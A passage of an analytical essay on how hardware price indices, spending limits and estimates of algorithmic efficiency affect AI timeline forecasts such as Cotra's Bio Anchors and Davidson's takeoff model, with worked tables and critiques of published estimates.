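|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 21 years | 6.6 | 12.2 | 430 |
| Grows 1.37 times a year | 5.8 | 9.8 | 44 |
| Grows 1.49 times a year | 5.6 | 9.2 | 35 |
| Doubles every 0.93 years | 4.9 | 7.5 | 19 |

*Years to gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute.*

Choosing the fastest index instead of the slowest changes the forecast date by less than two years when all the model's inputs are growing, but by more than 400 years when only price-performance is still improving.

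For small errors, there is a simple approximation:

change in years ≈ −*T* × (error in log₁₀ *p*) / (total growth in orders of magnitude per year)

Overstating the logarithmic growth rate of price-performance by 10 percent shortens the forecast wait by about 1.3 percent if price-performance accounts for 13 percent of total growth, and by about 9 percent if it is the only source of growth.

### When spending reaches a limit

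A wrong price index does not change estimates of how much computation past models used. For a standard language model, researchers can calculate training compute without using prices, by counting about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text.

The choice of index affects how a forecaster explains growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year. If computation per dollar grew 1.37 times a year, the cost of a training run must have grown about 3.7 times a year. If computation per dollar instead doubled every 0.93 years, the cost grew only about 2.4 times a year.

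Both explanations give the same forecast as long as the overall trend continues. If physical computation grows fivefold a year, it takes 8.6 years to rise by six orders of magnitude. Their forecasts differ greatly if spending has a limit. For example, if the cost of a run can rise only another hundredfold, spending provides two of the six orders of magnitude, and cheaper computing has to provide the other four.

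| Computation per dollar | Implied past growth in cost per year | Years until cost has risen 100-fold | Years to six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 21 years | 4.8 times | 2.9 | 290 |
| Grows 1.37 times a year | 3.7 times | 3.6 | 29 |
| Grows 1.49 times a year | 3.4 times | 3.8 | 23 |
| Doubles every 0.93 years | 2.4 times | 5.3 | 12 |

*All four rows fit the same growth in training compute, 5 times a year. Algorithmic progress is left out.*

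Overstating progress in price-performance therefore inflates a compute forecast in two ways. The forecaster overestimates both how far the budget is from its limit and how fast compute will grow after the budget reaches it.

Spending data provide a check on these rows. Epoch AI's estimate that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year fits the two middle rows best, although such estimates usually rest on hardware prices. Companies' accounts are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that total spending on computation is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. These totals also cover research experiments and serving customers, so they don't measure the cost of a single training run, but they suggest that the top and bottom rows are wrong.

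The same figures show that spending limits may be close. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Cotra's limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's output was about $200 billion in 2020. If Anthropic's total spending quadrupled each year, it would pass that amount in 14 months, although Cotra's limit applies to a single training run.

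### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's Bio Anchors model rests largely on one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an extremely expensive method, such as simulating all of animal evolution, eventually becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist ran the model with different amounts of hardware progress. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34 percent if computers never improved, 52 percent if price-performance rose about 860-fold, and 78 percent with Cotra's full forecast, a rise of nearly seven orders of magnitude.

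Cotra's limits explain these results. If an economy of about $20 trillion grows 3 percent a year, 1 percent of it will be roughly $2 trillion by 2100. At the 2020 price, that buys 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the floor for the human lifetime anchor, slightly below the floor for the short-horizon network, and far below the floors for the other four. At the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, it buys 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is above all six floors.

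In his 2026 essay, Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first. If hardware keeps improving, the model is still useful for calculating a date. He adds that AI seems likely to reach the threshold before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption of continued hardware progress turned out not to matter much.

The reply holds for early dates, but the objection holds for late ones. By 2031, Cotra's price series has risen by only 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the budget for the largest training run has risen by more than three. On her inputs, however, spending reaches its limit in about 2042, and the requirement for the medium-horizon network, her most heavily weighted anchor, reaches its floor at about the same time. After that, cheaper computing accounts for about 90 percent of the growth in compute available for the largest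 training run. Much of the probability that Bio Anchors assigns to the second half of the century therefore depends on the price series.

Alexander also concedes nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two roughly estimated inputs, but he thinks the decisive input was algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar criticism, that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation required, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends used to convert it into a date.

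### Errors in the starting level

A model that converts dollars into FLOP also needs the right price to start from. Cotra's original series gave 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025. In 2022 she revised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, which is 9.5 times as much. According to Hadshar, she had three reasons:

- The original figure used Nvidia's V100 chip, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful.
- It used a public rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies paid two to three times less.
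- It assumed that training runs achieve a third of a chip's peak speed, and this had risen to about half.

Together these corrections give a factor between 6 and 13.5. Two of them involve choices every index builder has to make about whose price to use and whether to count peak or achieved speed.

The shift in the forecast date, in years, is the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the total annual growth factor. If only price-performance improves, doubling every 2.5 years, a 9.5-fold error moves the date by 8 years. If spending also grows and algorithms also improve at Cotra's rates, the same error moves the date by about 2.5 years. If total growth is 10.7-fold a year, the error moves the date by just under one year.

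If a forecaster starts from the counted FLOP of an existing training run instead of a budget, the forecast depends on the growth rate of the price index but not on its level.

### Counting the same gain twice

Shorter number formats are easy to count twice, because they can be treated as cheaper hardware or as better training methods. Cotra included the doubling from 8-bit numbers in her price forecast. Anyone who uses her prices and also counts low-precision training as an algorithmic improvement counts that doubling twice. This one-time error moves the forecast date 3.5 months earlier if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year.

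The error is larger if it becomes part of a growth rate. Suppose chips halve the number of bits they use per number every four years, about the pace from 16 bits in 2016 to 4 bits in 2024, and both the price series and the algorithmic series include the resulting gain. Total growth is then overstated by 0.075 orders of magnitude a year. Correcting this lengthens the wait in the worked example from 5.8 years to 6.3, or from 9.8 to 11.1 once spending and training length stop growing.

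Epoch AI's spending-weighted index carries the opposite risk because it leaves out the gain from shorter number formats. A forecaster who needs operations per dollar in whatever format developers use has to add that gain once, to either the price series or the algorithmic series.

Measures based on the cost of a result can also cause double counting. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This decline already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so multiplying it by a price-performance trend would count that effect twice.

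### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Open Philanthropy's summary puts the gap at 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute and the median time to close it at three years. To close it in that time, effective compute would have to grow about 21-fold a year on average. At the worked example's rate of 10.7-fold a year, it would take 3.9 years.

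Growth in price-performance speeds up because the model is semi-endogenous, meaning that progress depends on research effort, and AI systems contribute more of that effort as they improve. The growth rate is therefore partly an output of the model. The modeller uses the historical price series earlier, to estimate how much progress a given amount of hardware research produces.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that total research input has grown 10 percent a year and price-performance 37 percent. Each doubling of input then brings 3.3 doublings of price-performance. If the index instead shows price-performance growing 49 percent a year, each doubling of input appears to bring 4.2. Now suppose AI raises the growth of research input to 50 percent a year. Price-performance then multiplies by 3.8 each year using the 3.3 estimate, and by 5.4 using the 4.2 estimate. The gap between the two growth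 rates, measured in orders of magnitude per year, has quadrupled, so an index error that hardly affects near-term forecasts becomes important during the takeoff.

### Forecasts without a price series

Some newer forecasts extrapolate training compute or capability directly. In 2022, Epoch AI projected training compute from its recent doubling time of about 6 months, with no separate terms for price and spending. It assumed that this pace would last another 8 to 18 years and then slow to the historical trend associated with Moore's law. The projection passed the median of Cotra's anchors in about August 2046, not counting algorithmic progress.

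The price trend affects this projection only after the slowdown. The date of the slowdown has a large effect, because doubling every 6 months adds 4.8 orders of magnitude in 8 years and 10.8 in 18 years.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale without using prices. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extrapolating the index avoids the problems of measuring prices, but the forecaster still has to choose which models and years to include in the trend.

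The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also sets a threshold in a unit other than FLOP. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its team guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. The research group METR measures progress on this scale by finding the length of task, in human working time, that each AI model completes half the time. METR plots these lengths against the models' release dates, so a forecast that extends the trend to the threshold uses no price series.

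Compute prices matter to a task-length forecast if the forecaster treats training compute as a driver of the trend. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's task lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. By the relation in its title, tasks 20 times as long require about 70 times as much training compute. Reaching that level takes 2.7 years if training compute grows fivefold each year, but 14 years if budgets stop growing and only price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.37 a year. The relation probably overstates the effect of compute, since newer models also have better algorithms.

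Forecasts that leave out prices assume that whatever has driven the capability trend will continue. If spending slows, a forecaster can't tell from that trend alone how much progress would remain, and so needs a price series.

### Which training runs count

Counting training compute directly also involves index choices, because the growth rate depends on which AI models are included and where the analyst divides the series. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered more models over a longer period and divided the data into eras.

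| Series | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs from 2012 | 3.5 | 11 times | 6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before 2010 | 20 | 1.5 times | 33 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, from about 2010 | 6 | 4 times | 10 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models from late 2015 | 10 | 2.3 times | 17 |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models from 2020 | 5.2 | 5 times | 9 |

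Sevilla and colleagues treat the largest models from late 2015 onwards as a separate group because they used 10 to 100 times as much computation as other models of the time. A single line fitted through smaller models before that date and the much larger ones after it is steeper than the trend in either group. OpenAI's data covered about five years with this jump near the middle, which would add 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to the fitted slope. Without the jump, OpenAI's doubling time would have been between five and eight months, in line with the later estimate.

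The faster trend influenced the spending forecast in Bio Anchors. Hadshar lists OpenAI's analysis among Cotra's reasons for expecting a $1 billion training run by 2025. Cotra judged this less likely in 2022, after technology shares fell.

Epoch AI's current estimate of compute growth covers only language models that rank among the five largest, and its 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times a year. The worked example assumed that physical computation grows 3.6 times a year. Raising that rate to 5 shortens the time needed to gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute from 5.8 years to 5.1. This moves the forecast date more than switching from Epoch AI's older GPU series to its 2026 price index does.

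## Algorithmic efficiency and the record of past forecasts

At recent rates, better algorithms account for nearly half the growth in effective compute. They are also the input that the best-known timeline forecasts got most wrong. Measuring their contribution involves many of the same choices as building a price index.

### Effective compute as a quality-adjusted index

In an example from Open Philanthropy, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. A 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP. This is a quality adjustment like those in computer price statistics, with 2020 software as the base.

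Researchers measure the size of the adjustment by comparing how much computation an old and a new training method need to reach the same performance. The ratio can depend on the level of performance they choose. Suppose the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a modest score and the new one needs 10¹⁹, a tenfold gain. For a higher score, the old method might need 10²⁴ and the new one 10²², a hundredfold gain. A forecaster who multiplies physical computation by a single efficiency figure has to pick one of these.

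Retraining old models is expensive, so many studies estimate efficiency indirectly, by calculating how much performance should have improved from extra computation alone and crediting the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that measured inputs don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of better training data and any errors in the compute estimates. If a study understates the growth of physical computation by 10 percent a year, it overstates algorithmic progress by about the same amount.

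### From AlexNet to Cotra's forecast

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided using the residual by holding performance fixed. They took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, a leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On the trend across all six models, the computation needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved 1.7 times a year. The measurement is direct, but it covers only one task, at a 2012 level of performance.

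Cotra relied mainly on this result for Bio Anchors, with some supporting evidence from other fields. From 1996 to 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months. Grace's 2013 study of areas such as chess and Go found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, and Cotra had a second-hand estimate that this meant a halving every 13 to 36 months.

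She then used her judgement to slow the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the resulting forecast at 1.3 times a year and the measured rate at 3.0. Over five years, the forecast rate compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, the unadjusted Hernandez and Brown rate to 13-fold, and the measured rate to 243-fold. In log terms, Cotra's adjustment therefore explains about 30 percent of the gap between the forecast and the measured rate, and the rest was already in the evidence she started from.

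Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simple improvements, while tasks at the frontier of AI left much more room for progress. Later experiments suggest that the amount of computation also matters.

### Gains that grow with scale

A 2024 Epoch AI study of hundreds of language models estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

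In one study, researchers changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers can therefore overstate progress considerably.

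They also trained two kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced it. At a modest level of performance, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a higher level, which takes more computation, it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023:

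| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

This total equals a 2.1-fold gain per year. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or inventions they did not test. With a small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

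The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP was about a million times the scale at which the fitted curves begin. The figure is also sensitive to small errors in how fast LSTMs improve with size. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage in 2023.

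If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers trained with more computation each year. The models' efficiency rises 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all against a standard Transformer, because their advantage over it stays constant at twofold.

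Mixing the two comparisons would make the forecast too early. Suppose a capability needs a million times today's training compute with today's Transformers, and physical computation grows 4.1 times a year. Reaching it takes 9.8 years. A forecaster who also counts the 63 percent annual gain gets 7.3 years, but that gain is measured against LSTMs, and the compute requirement already assumes Transformers.

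*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if automated research produced a leap in algorithms, much of the benefit would not come until more chips were available.

### Estimates that measure different things

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three estimates that seem to agree. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a threefold improvement a year, or a halving every 7½ months.

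The essay argues that the agreement is a coincidence. Epoch AI's method credits the switch from LSTMs to Transformers again each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, which can fall quickly when developers train small models on the output of large ones.

Amodei's figure may include gains that other people count as hardware. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate falls to 40 percent until engineers restore it to 60. Amodei might count the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who assumes a constant 60 percent when converting chips into computation has already counted that gain as hardware. This explanation is a conjecture by an author who reports no experience training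 language models.

The essay's own estimate is less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate covers only changes to the core learning algorithm and excludes the Transformer itself, better balance between model size and data, and improvements in the data.

| Estimate | Factor per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Training compute to match AlexNet |
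| Epoch AI | 2.8 | Training compute for language models at equal performance |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | Modern training against an LSTM, at the budgets of typical notable models |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3 | Core learning algorithm only, since 2018 |
| Amodei | 4 | Training cost, possibly with some hardware gains |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Cost of running a model at a given score, after removing hardware |

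Estimates also depend on which models are in the sample. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a higher estimate because two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely drove it. He said their developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. When a later model matches one of them with ordinary methods, progress looks very fast. Shah distinguished a series that follows the most capable models from one that follows the most efficient.

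OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026, a small model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at a training cost of $73. The essay suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning software to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

The factor of 6 is based on price-performance growing 30 percent a year for seven years. At 37 percent, the rate in Epoch AI's series for leading GPUs, it would be 9, and the factor left for everything else would be 66 instead of 100. Errors in a hardware index therefore directly change any estimate of algorithmic progress that starts from dollar figures.

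### The price of a benchmark score

*The Price of Progress* depends on a hardware index in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Like the hedonic index of AI services, their regression estimates how price changes at constant quality:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed benchmark score) + β₂ × time + error

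The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly price change for a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price. In this sample, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. On a software engineering test it fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the 90 percent interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

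The rate at which prices fall also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much algorithms contribute to falling prices in two steps. First, they use only open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep profit margins low, and changes in margins should affect prices less. Then they divide the fall in price by the improvement in hardware. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of open-weight models fell 4.60-fold a year, and dividing by 1.43 for hardware gives 3.22-fold a year for algorithms.

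The divisor of 1.43 seems to come from confusing a rise in performance per dollar with a fall in cost. Gundlach and colleagues treat Rahman's hardware trend as a 30 percent annual fall in cost, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. But the title of Rahman's analysis describes a 30 percent annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.30 and a cost fall of 23 percent. The next table shows the result recalculated with a divisor of 1.30 and with the 1.49 from Epoch AI's spending-weighted index.

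| Open-weight sample | Total price fall | Divided by 1.30 | Divided by 1.43 (published) | Divided by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, main sample | 4.60 | 3.54 | 3.22 | 3.09 |
| Mathematics, main sample | 4.68 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.14 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all models | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, all models | 2.66 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 1.79 |

*Factors per year. A value below 1 means that efficiency appears to get worse.*

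Correcting the divisor raises the estimate from about 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond. Model selection matters much more. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the estimated algorithmic progress on GPQA-Diamond disappears.

A forecaster can avoid the divisor problem by using the same hardware index throughout. Dividing the total price fall of 4.60 by 1.43 gives the published algorithmic progress figure of 3.22, and multiplying that by 1.43 to predict future prices returns 4.60. Multiplying it by Rahman's 1.30 instead gives only 4.19.

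A larger problem is that the hardware index leaves out memory. Epoch AI's series for leading GPUs uses peak speeds, so if better memory makes a model cheaper to run, the calculation attributes the saving to algorithms. Li's index for AI agents, which counts memory, rose 1.8 times as much in one year as 8-bit computing capacity. If hardware had improved that much faster than its peak speed throughout 2024 and 2025, the estimate of 3.2 would fall to 1.8.

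In the same data, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. A forecast that extends a trend in benchmark scores therefore assumes that users will keep spending more on each task.

### Two retrospectives on the forecasts

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's measurements of how fast AI inputs had grown. Alexander drew on that work in February 2026 to explain why Bio Anchors had put transformative AI in the 2050s. By his account, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, and the corrected model gives a date of 2030.

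Alexander writes that the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure may be a mistake, because it is also his measured growth rate for physical computation alone. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold. In log terms, algorithms account for 77 percent of the error if the forecast was 3.6-fold and 58 percent if it was 2.5-fold, in which case much of the rest comes from physical computation.

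The corrected growth rates explain only part of the move to 2030. In Crox's calculations, they bring the date of full economic automation forward from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, after judging that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That change alone moves the date to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028. The figure of 2030 is an average over scenarios, some of which include slower growth in spending.

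These results weaken Alexander's claim that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current forecasts. He also notes that 2030 matches what many people now expect, but those expectations could be wrong too, so the match cannot confirm the model.

Another objection to Alexander's account came from a critic who suggested that Cotra may have felt social pressure to reach a respectable date, and would have adjusted other inputs if the algorithmic trend had been faster. The critic pointed out that when she shortened her timelines in 2022, she changed about five things, none of which was simply faster algorithms. Alexander answered that Hernandez and Brown was the only study of its kind available to her, so she had little freedom over that input.

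Another critic rejected the method itself, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the true answer, and that the evolution anchor mostly counts computation in the nervous systems of nematode worms. The critic also argued that Alexander had understated the importance of reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when used. Bio Anchors tracks training computation and leaves this out. Another reader replied that the gain is limited because longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. If so, the price of computation matters for running AI as well as for training it.

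Forecasts can also err in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### When the hardware index matters

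For growth between 2020 and 2025, the choice of hardware index hardly matters. In Alexander's account, Cotra's price trend was nearly right and her forecast still failed. Her doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 1.32 times a year, compared with 1.37 in Epoch AI's series for leading GPUs, which is a difference of a factor of 1.2 over five years. Even the faster rate of 1.49 would make the difference only 1.8, while the error in algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of 65.

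But comparing growth rates cannot reveal an error in the starting level. Cotra revised her price level for 2025 by a factor of 9.5, which on a log scale is more than half the size of the algorithmic error.

The other inputs also cannot keep growing as they did. Frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Unless training runs become longer, the largest runs' share of new computing power must double every year. Once that share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Price-performance would then account for roughly 43 percent of its growth, up from 25 percent.

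If spending also stops growing, the importance of the hardware index depends on why algorithms improve. The next table compares two assumptions. In the first row, efficiency triples every year regardless of training compute. In the second, it improves only as training compute grows, by a factor of 2.2 for every tenfold increase, as the 63 percent figure implies.

| Source of algorithmic progress | Price-performance grows 1.37 times a year | Price-performance grows 1.49 times a year |
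|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Training compute | 33 | 26 |

*Years to gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute with constant spending.*

The second row is an extreme case, because researchers would probably still find some improvements that work at a fixed scale. It also measures efficiency relative to LSTMs, so the threshold must be measured the same way. Changing the hardware index moves the date by about half a year under the first assumption and by seven years under the second, where cheaper computation also brings the gains in algorithmic efficiency.
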